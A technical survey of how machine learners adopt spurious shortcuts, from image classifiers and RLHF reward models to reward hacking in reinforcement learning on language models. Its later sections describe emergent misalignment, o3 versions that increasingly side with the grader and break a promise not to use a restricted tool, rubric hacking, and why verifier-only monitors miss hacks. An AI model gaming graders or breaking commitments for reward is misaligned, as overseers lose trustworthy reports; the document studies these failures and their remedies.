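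Weighting is a weak remedy for large models because it loses its effect once they can fit every sample. Sagawa and colleagues note that when a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, the weights don't change the solution that gradient descent eventually approaches. They got better results by discarding images until all four combinations were equally common, which left 3.4% of the portraits. A large network trained on these had an error of 15.1% on the worst combination and 11.1% on average, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network trained on all the portraits with weights. In the balanced set, gender no longer predicted hair colour, so a learner relying on it would still have needed a full bit to encode each label.

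Sagawa and colleagues found the harmful effect of size only with weighting. Without it, both small and large models did badly on the rare combinations. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the unweighted case more closely in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, since designers often don't know which groups to weight. They varied the depth and width of several image classifiers and of BERT, a language model, and found that larger models did no worse on the rare groups in any setting.

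Some larger networks did better if they had been pretrained (trained earlier on other data), but networks that started from random weights did not improve with size. On photographs of birds against land or water, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less error on the worst group than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained language models also did better at judging how two sentences relate.

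### What pretraining changes

Pretraining can change which pattern is coarse, because description length depends on the learner. If pretraining reduces the intended pattern's extra description length from 1,000 bits to 100, and the pattern still saves 0.1 bit per sample, the crossover falls from 10,000 samples to 1,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining works this way, but all the networks in their experiments started from random weights.

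Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found further evidence that difficulty depends on the learner. They trained several kinds of model to tell pairs of image categories apart. Which pairs were hard varied by model, and the difficulty ranking for a simple model trained on pixels had little in common with the ranking for a classifier built on features learned from a billion Instagram pictures. The distance between two categories' average images explained almost none of the difference in difficulty.

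Good pretrained features can help a model learn the intended pattern instead of a spurious one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that image classifiers were less vulnerable to shortcuts when their feature-extracting layers had trained on clean data, because the final layers then had to use the intended features.

For a pretrained language model, the spurious pattern isn't always the easier one. Cruz and colleagues measured description lengths in GPT-2 for six tasks based on film reviews. In one task, the spurious feature had a length of 117 and the intended feature 207. In three others, the intended feature had the shorter description and so was the coarser pattern, in one case by a factor of more than five.

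A language model can learn a spurious pattern instead of one it has already learned well, if the spurious one has no exceptions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset of restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions the ambiance and no negative one does. Judging whether a review is positive should be easy for a pretrained language model, but the model learned to predict a positive review whenever the text mentioned the ambiance.

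Pretraining can also supply the unintended pattern. When a pretrained language model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrowly harmful task such as writing insecure code, it may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training data fit both a narrow rule about code and a broad rule about behaving badly. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more stable and more efficient. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This suggests that much of the generalisation depends on what the model already represents.

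*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the coding task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping early could avoid the problem. This is the opposite of the order one might expect if the broad rule is more efficient. Only 2 of 12 open models became broadly misaligned consistently, and both had over 200 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues, however, tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned at the same or lower training loss. The two findings are compatible if a model can master the task while its loss is still falling.

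Familiarity from pretraining also affects the size of the gradient. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the gradient towards a spurious trait is larger when the trait is more surprising to the pretrained model. Safety training, which makes harmful behaviour less likely, would then increase this gradient when the fine-tuning data contain such behaviour. A pattern is learned fastest if the model can already represent it but doesn't yet use it.

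Reinforcement learning on language models can leave an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun. If a grader always rewards what the designers want, a model can earn full reward either by doing the task as intended or by working out what the grader rewards. To tell these strategies apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wanted the opposite. The other set reversed this. They then measured how closely each copy's code matched the style the grader supposedly rewarded.

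They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, while their preferences among the other authorities changed much less. In another test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a large effect on whether the late version kept its promise, but only a small effect on whether the early version did. Unlike the CoinRun experiment, this one did not start from a reward known to be correct, so grading errors may also have taught the model to pay attention to the grader.

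## Coarse patterns in reward models trained on human preferences

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, but designers rarely have a correct reward for open-ended work such as writing or giving advice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgements on pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and train a language model to score highly on the reward model. The language model can then exploit any shortcut that the reward model has learned, such as scoring responses by their length.

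### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A rater sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks one. The reward model gives each response $y$ a score $r(x, y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises

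$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the rater picked and $y_l$ is the other one. This is cross-entropy applied to differences between responses. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. Each pair then pushes the weights by

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi,$$

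so at $\theta = 0$ the average push is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$. A feature's per-sample signal is half the average amount by which winners exceed losers on it, and pairs that tie on the feature contribute nothing.

Training on human preferences can favour length over correctness. Suppose the two responses always differ in length and raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. If each pair scores +1 when raters pick the longer response and −1 when they pick the shorter, the average score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose also that only a fifth of pairs contain one correct and one incorrect response, and that raters check the facts in half of those, always picking the correct response, and choose at random in the other half. They then pick the correct response in 75% of those pairs. Scoring correctness the same way, with 0 for all other pairs, gives an average of 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.1,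 half the signal for length. Length is also easier to detect than correctness, since recognising a wrong dose, for example, requires some medical knowledge.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in models with 7 billion parameters. They used human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after reinforcement learning. The last column gives the share of the total reward gain that remained among responses of similar length.

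| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens, before and after | Gain at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because responses from before and after training overlapped little in length. In a second WebGPT run, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the share was 15%.

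On WebGPT, length predicted the raters' choices poorly, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with it. Both can be true because the reward model had apparently learned little else, as it agreed with the raters on only 61.5% of pairs. If a reward model can use little besides length, length accounts for nearly all the differences between its scores, even if those differences are small. Reinforcement learning then raises the score by making responses longer.

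A small set of easy examples may teach reward models to favour longer responses. Singhal and colleagues tracked a reward model's confidence on each training pair, which stayed near zero for most pairs. When the model was confident, it had usually chosen the longer response, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

They also removed pairs until the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing, so an imbalance in the data can't fully explain it.

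Length is the best-studied case, but *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* also lists an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the shortcuts that reward models exploit.

### Whether raters really prefer long answers

A longer answer often explains more, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. If raters choose long answers for the information in them, a reward model that rewards padding has learned a spurious pattern. But the same model predicts raters correctly if they like padding. If the designers consider that a fault, fitting the model more closely to the ratings would not fix it, because the ratings themselves favour padding.

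One way to tell these cases apart is to change an answer's length without changing its content and ask raters to choose again. Comparing responses of similar length shows how the language model got its reward, but not what the raters valued.

The study's other results give some indirect evidence, although they come from language models imitating human raters. Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended only on length. Its answers beat the starting model's in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, about as often as those of a model trained on the learned reward (58%, 58% and 63%). The simulated raters were not judging by length alone, however. When the researchers sampled eight WebGPT answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they were longer, averaging 141 tokens against the length-trained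 model's 118. Training for length had evidently changed something else about the answers too.

On Stack, the model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, while the standard model's averaged 257. The shorter answers won 57% of comparisons. Here, at least, the standard reward model overvalued length even by the simulated raters' standards.

### Robots with a known true reward

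Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated preferences from a known reward function, which avoided the question of what raters want. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The researchers mixed an expert's actions with random ones to produce attempts of varying quality, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of attempts for each task. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

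| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning had worked as intended and the error was in the rewards.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model had learned a small positive weight for it. Such a weight barely affects accuracy while speeds stay in a normal range. If the weight is 0.01, a difference of 5 units of speed changes the score by 0.05, but a policy that spins 1,000 units faster gains 10. A policy can therefore exploit a pattern that contributes very little to the reward model's predictions on ordinary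 data. This contradicts the simple version of the argument, in which the hack comes from the strongest pattern in the training signal.

The feeding task fits that version better. The spoon had nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned a straight-line rule that moving it further in that direction was good. The reward should have started to fall once the spoon passed the mouth. Because it didn't, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

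Tien and colleagues also removed distractor features, which are inputs such as joint angles that have no effect on the true reward. The reaching policy improved as they removed more distractors. The feeding policy didn't, because its main error concerned the position of the spoon, which does affect the true reward.

In the scratching task, removing the distractors wasn't enough, even with perfect labels and more data. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The reward model could in principle have computed this from its other inputs, but the new input made the intended pattern much more available. In a running task, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was already an input, and the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward.

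More data could also produce worse policies when some labels were wrong. To imitate human error, Tien and colleagues chose the winner of each pair at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so mistakes were most common when two attempts were nearly equal. Just under 3% of labels were wrong in both the medium and the large dataset, but the large one appeared to produce worse policies. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. With perfect labels, going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%. The experiments don't establish why noise reversed the effect of extra data.

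*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes similar failures in rewards for text. An undesirable pattern can earn a high reward because labelling errors correlate with it, because it naturally correlates with favourable labels, or because the language model begins to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. In each case, the reward can look accurate on familiar data while reinforcement learning amplifies the pattern.

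### When a spurious weight survives unlimited data

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, asked whether enough comparisons would remove a spurious feature's weight. They analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified model, the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score multiplied by a constant $\beta$. They divided the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which don't.

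If the score differences stay small, training settles where

$$\Sigma\,\theta^* = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top],$$

with $\theta^*$ measured from the starting weights. Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Scale both so that their average squared difference is 1, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences. The final weight on length is then

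$$\theta^*_{\text{length}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{length}} - \rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The two terms in the numerator correspond to the two mechanisms that Moya and colleagues identify: winners may be longer than losers on average, and length may correlate with quality. According to their theorem, if either is true, length "generically" gets a nonzero weight, however much data there is.

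"Generically" excludes an important case. Suppose $\rho = 0.5$ and winners exceed losers in quality by 0.4 on average. If raters judge only quality, with Bradley-Terry errors, winners will also be longer by about 0.2, because better answers tend to be longer. The numerator is then 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, so length gets no weight. If winners are instead longer by 0.3, length gets 40% as much weight as quality. In this example, length gets a positive weight only if winners are longer than their quality explains.

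*tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, the researchers' own summary of the result, makes the stronger claim that spurious weights arise even when the preference data perfectly match the true quality of the responses. That can happen if raters' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, for instance if they always pick the better response even when it is only slightly better, but it doesn't happen in the example above.

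Even there, the first update is proportional to $\mu$, so length initially gets half as much weight as quality. It loses that weight only later, as the coarse feature does in the two-feature example.

Moya and colleagues found no such recovery in an experiment with a small neural network. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

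### Training on ties

Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to choose the "winner" of each at random. If one response leads the other by a score of $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Quality can't contribute to the lead because the responses are equally good, so training reduces the loss by shrinking the spurious weights. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs, and let $k$ be the average squared spurious difference in ties divided by that in ordinary pairs. Under simplifying assumptions, the spurious weights shrink to at most

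$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)k}$$

of their former size. With 30% ties and $k = 5$, that is about a third.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with about one billion parameters choosing between two hotels. Facts such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with quality during training. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

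| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data alone doesn't explain why the second set worked better. But the researchers had decided in advance what made a hotel good, and real preference data don't include that information.

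In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) looked for the most useful ties. A tie produces no gradient if the model already scores both responses equally. They therefore suggest choosing the ties where the model's scores for the two responses differ most, which doesn't require knowing the spurious features. Their selection methods reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

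Tie training still depends on someone judging that two responses are equally good. If raters like padding, they may rate a long answer equal to a short one that is slightly better, and training on such ties would preserve some of the bias. A commenter on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* made a similar point about answers that only look good to a fallible judge. The reply conceded that tie training can't go beyond the best judgement available. If a careful judge selects the ties, tie training can still reduce the weight on features that would fool a more careless one.

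### Rubrics in place of learned preferences

A rubric replaces the overall preference with a list of written criteria. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether a response meets each one. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met,

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Length earns nothing unless a criterion or the judge favours it.

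But adding up the criteria can also create coarse patterns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose the model meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_k$. If we multiply probability by advantage, as in Geodesic's model, the push towards meeting criterion $k$ is proportional to $w_k\,p_k(1-p_k)$. A critical criterion with weight 3 that 1% of responses meet gets a push of about 0.03. An easy one with weight 1 that half of them meet gets 0.25, more than eight times as much.

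The judge may also have biases that the rubric doesn't mention. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced a known bias by adding a 0.5 bonus to the judge's score for a superficial feature, and tracked the score without the bonus separately. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight runs. The researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that responses with the feature were more likely to do the task well.

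| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

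Every feature earned the same bonus, so the size of the bonus can't explain the differences in timing. The researchers suggest that the rest of the score also reinforces features that are common among good answers. Six runs can't rule out other explanations, such as how often the model initially produced each feature. The researchers suspect that rarity prevented hacking in the other two runs.

The hacking lowered performance on a health benchmark. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

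A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In a medical experiment from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong language models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. No doctors took part in this comparison, and the judges may have been biased when they worked without the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* has the same difficulty because it measures hacking by how far the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

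It leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

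## How reinforcement learning chooses between a hack and an honest solution

A faulty rubric, reward model or verifier can reward a hack, but a language model learns the hack only if its outputs include that hack during training. What the model tends to do at the start of training therefore affects what it learns.

### The push on each action

Suppose a model chooses among a few actions. A softmax policy gives each action $i$ an adjustable number $\theta_i$, called its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

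$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Let $r_i$ be the reward for action $i$, and let $J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$ be the average reward. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other probability $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\pi_i\pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

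The term in brackets is the action's advantage, so each logit changes in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. This product is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of per-sample signal. Training therefore barely reinforces a behaviour that the model almost never tries, even if its advantage is large, whereas a labelled photograph in supervised learning pushes a network even towards a pattern it has never used.

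### When the hack pays more

Geodesic applies this to a model that can solve only 80% of its tasks honestly but has a hack that always works. Failure receives a reward of 0, an honest attempt receives 0.8 on average, and the hack receives 1. Suppose the model initially fails 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.082.

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
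| Failure | 0.90 | −0.082 | −0.074 |
| Honest attempt | 0.09 | 0.718 | 0.065 |
| Hack | 0.01 | 0.918 | 0.009 |

The hack has the larger advantage, but the honest solution's logit grows seven times as fast because the model tries the honest solution nine times as often.

Now suppose the model no longer fails, and makes honest attempts 97% of the time and hacks 3%. The average reward is 0.806, slightly more than the reward for an honest attempt. The push is −0.006 on the honest logit and +0.006 on the hack logit, so the model begins to shift from the honest solution, which it learned first, to the hack. In general, the honest logit starts to fall once hacks are more than four times as common as failures.

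Following the exact gradient from the original starting point gives roughly these probabilities:

| Time | Honest attempts | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% |
| 9 | 49% | 2% |
| 30 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 450 | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| about 1,800 | 50% | 50% |

The hack takes about 200 times as long as the honest solution to reach 50%. The switch is abrupt, since the hack goes from 10% to 50% in the last 35 units of time. A long stretch of honest behaviour is therefore weak evidence that more training would be safe.

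The initial probabilities determine what this model learns first, but with enough training it always ends up with the action that has the highest reward. If honest attempts and hacks start out equally likely, it learns the hack directly. Making the hack rarer only delays the switch to it. Once failures have disappeared, a hack with probability $k$ takes over after a time of about $2.5/k$, so making it ten times rarer allows roughly ten times as much training before that happens.

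That can still be useful, because real training runs are finite. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), a study of language models that do command-line tasks, found that training on more diverse worked examples before reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking. It attributes this to the examples making the model better at the tasks, which corresponds to starting reinforcement learning with more honest successes.

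Real training also relies on sampled responses instead of the exact gradient. When a hack has a probability of 0.3%, only about 2% of groups of eight responses contain one, and the other groups give it no reinforcement. But if a few samples early in training happen to contain a rare hack, it can become common. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs learned the hack from starting points where the exact gradient led to the honest solution over the same number of steps. Runs from the same starting point sometimes ended far apart. When two actions earned the same reward, larger groups and smaller learning rates brought the runs closer together.

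### When both pay the same

In the digit problem, a copied hint and a correct solution both earn a reward of 1. For two actions $a$ and $b$ with the same reward $r$, subtracting one logit's rate of change from the other's gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a - \pi_b)(r - J).$$

If $r$ is the highest reward and the model still sometimes takes an action with a lower reward, $r - J$ is positive. Whichever is more common, the hack or the correct solution, then pulls further ahead. Suppose the model fails 90% of the time, hacks 6% of the time and solves the task 4% of the time. By the time training on the exact gradient has reduced failures to 1%, hacks have risen to about 91% and correct solutions to only about 8%. The reward can't reverse this, because it is the same for a hack and a correct solution.

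Geodesic gives a short proof that the ratio always grows, and credits the first proof to Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Their theorem covers a model that mixes several fixed policies and adjusts only how often it uses each. Policies that earn less than the maximum reward disappear, and among those that earn the maximum, any initial lead grows.

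They also trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model used each name about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward that depended on the answer and not the name. The model took on Alice's character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

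Training selected one of the model's existing policies, along with behaviour that the reward had never tested. But Bob earned no reward on the A questions, so the experiment shows that reward selects between policies, and doesn't test how one policy's lead over an equally good one grows.

Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. Suppose two patterns of thought lead to the same actions during training, one aimed at helping and the other at getting a high score. They earn equal rewards, so the pattern that is already more common than the other becomes even more common relative to it. In the simulations, runs that started with different mixtures of the two patterns looked identical throughout training but behaved differently on new tasks.

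### When hacks outgrow correct answers

The toy model gives each action its own logit. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so reinforcing one also changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues allow for this by dividing responses into correct answers ($G$), hacks ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). They assume the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let $p$ be the probability that a response is accepted and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is then $p_G = p(1-q)$, and the probability of a hack is $p_H = pq$.

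For each group $S$, let

$$\bar s_S = \nabla_\theta \log \Pr(S),$$

which is the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. Under the exact gradient, the odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2\Big].$$

The hacked share grows if and only if the sum in the square brackets is positive. The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It is proportional to $q$ because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted answers.

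If each group has its own single logit, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$. The hacked share then grows only if hacks already outnumber correct answers, as in the toy model. With shared parameters, the hacked share can grow even when hacks start out rarer than correct answers.

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on contextual bandits, simple models that take a prompt and choose one response from a fixed list. Four numbers described each response. One of these numbers averaged 1 for hacks, −1 for correct answers and −0.5 for rejected answers, which makes the initial leakage −1 and the initial hack bias $4q$. The hacked share should therefore grow if it starts above a quarter. In every run, two thirds of the model's responses were accepted at the start.

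| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | falls |

The middle row shows that a growing hacked share doesn't always mean falling correctness. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% while the hacked share rises from 20% to 30%, correctness still improves, from 48% to 63%. It falls only when

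$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

which means that the shift towards hacks costs more correct answers than rising acceptance adds.

Rejected answers can also change the outcome, so two models with the same initial rates of success and hacking can develop differently if they fail in different ways. The researchers kept the initial hacked share at 30% and moved the rejected answers' average to −1.5. Correct answers, at −1, lay between the rejected answers and the hacks, so moving the policy away from the rejected answers also moved it towards the hacks. Leakage became +1, and correctness soon began to fall. When they moved the average to 0.5, leakage became −3 and correctness kept rising.

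### How a shared pattern helps the hack

The formula also suggests how coarseness affects reinforcement learning. If the directions for hacks and correct answers are perpendicular, it simplifies to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p_H\|\bar s_H\|^2 - p_G\|\bar s_G\|^2.$$

Each direction is an average over many prompts and responses, so it is longer if the same parameter change works on every prompt than if different prompts need different changes. Copying may be a case where one change works on every prompt. A hack that is ten times rarer than the correct answer can still become more common relative to it if the hack's average direction is more than 3.2 times as long as the correct answer's, because the length is squared and 3.2 squared is about ten.

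This is a special case of the equation, and it still needs testing on language models. Moya and colleagues calculated the directions for their bandits but did not report them for the language model in the digit experiment. Toy models with a single prompt leave out this effect.

The directions also change as a network learns, so the condition for growth applies only to the current moment. The first bandits had fixed features, but the researchers repeated the experiment with a small neural network that learned its own features. The pattern was the same for all three initial hacked shares. That network had only 16 hidden units, so it was far smaller than a language model.

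### The collapse in the digit problem

The digit experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of its answers to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were hacks. After only 20 rounds and 320 sampled answers, Moya and colleagues found that acceptance had risen to 99.4% and correctness had fallen to 2.2%, with all five runs changing in the same direction. When the earlier supervised training used a different mix of examples, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

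The initial lead of hacks over correct answers seems too small to explain this collapse. If each group had its own logit and the same starting probabilities, about 27% of answers would still be correct when acceptance reached 99.4%. Copying is the same operation on every prompt, so its average direction may be unusually long. The optimiser and the small number of samples could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

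### What the verifier's scores can't reveal

Someone watching only the verifier's scores would have seen steady improvement. Moya and colleagues prove that a more careful analysis of the same information can't guarantee detection of hacks. Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of answer, but only the first kind is correct in one version of the task and only the second in another. The verifier gives the same rewards in both versions, so the same random choices lead to the same responses, gradients and updates. A monitor with access to only this record must classify the answers the same way in both versions, so it will misidentify the hacks in one of them. The argument also works if one version contains no hacks.

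Attempts to prevent hacking are limited for the same reason. An update that makes the first kind of answer rarer reduces hacks in one version of the task and correct answers in the other. Many training runs penalise moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the probability of hacks can rise, but also how far it can fall.

These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible definition of correctness, but not monitors that use some knowledge of the task. For example, a person who works out the first pair of digits and compares it with the model's answer has information the verifier never used.

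Moya and colleagues therefore added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their method uses the audited answers to estimate which direction of parameter change makes hacks more likely, then moves the parameters the opposite way. Part of that direction may also raise acceptance, and reversing that part could suppress correct answers along with hacks, so the method removes it first. When only a quarter of accepted answers are audited, the method gives each hack it finds four times the weight to make up for those it missed.

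| Training on the digit problem | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With audits of a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. A simpler correction that kept the whole direction eventually did about as well, reaching 98.4% correctness with full auditing, but it was slower. After five rounds, its correctness on a separate set of prompts was 65.6%, compared with 85.0% for the full method.

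The audits in this experiment were always right and could check any accepted answer. On harder tasks, auditors may make the same mistakes as the verifier or never examine some kinds of hack. The proof that the method works also assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the model might produce, so it does not cover the encouraging results with partial auditing.

### Reward errors that don't cause hacking

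Some verifier mistakes hardly affect training, and some even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which errors matter by working out which responses gain probability under the exact gradient. The analysis covers a softmax policy with one prompt, where each response has a fixed set of features.

A verifier error is usually harmless if the reward it gives a response is below the model's current average. When training follows the exact gradient, that average never falls, so the response's advantage stays negative. Suppose a model averages 0.3 and the verifier gives a worthless answer 0.1 instead of 0. The answer still loses probability, but slightly more slowly.

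Errors on very unlikely responses also have little effect for a given length of training. However, this is guaranteed only if the response's initial probability is low enough, and that threshold falls exponentially as training gets longer. The result is therefore consistent with Geodesic's example, where a hack that starts at 1% eventually takes over.

Harmful reward errors include giving a bad response more reward than the best one, which is the usual cause of reward hacking. A bad response with a middling reward can also do harm if the model already produces it far more often than the best response, because training raises its probability first and delays the better solution.

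For the same reason, a reward that is too low can help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. When the mediocre response was initially much more likely, a policy trained on the true reward concentrated on it and stalled. Wrongly scoring that response at −1 led the policy directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough.

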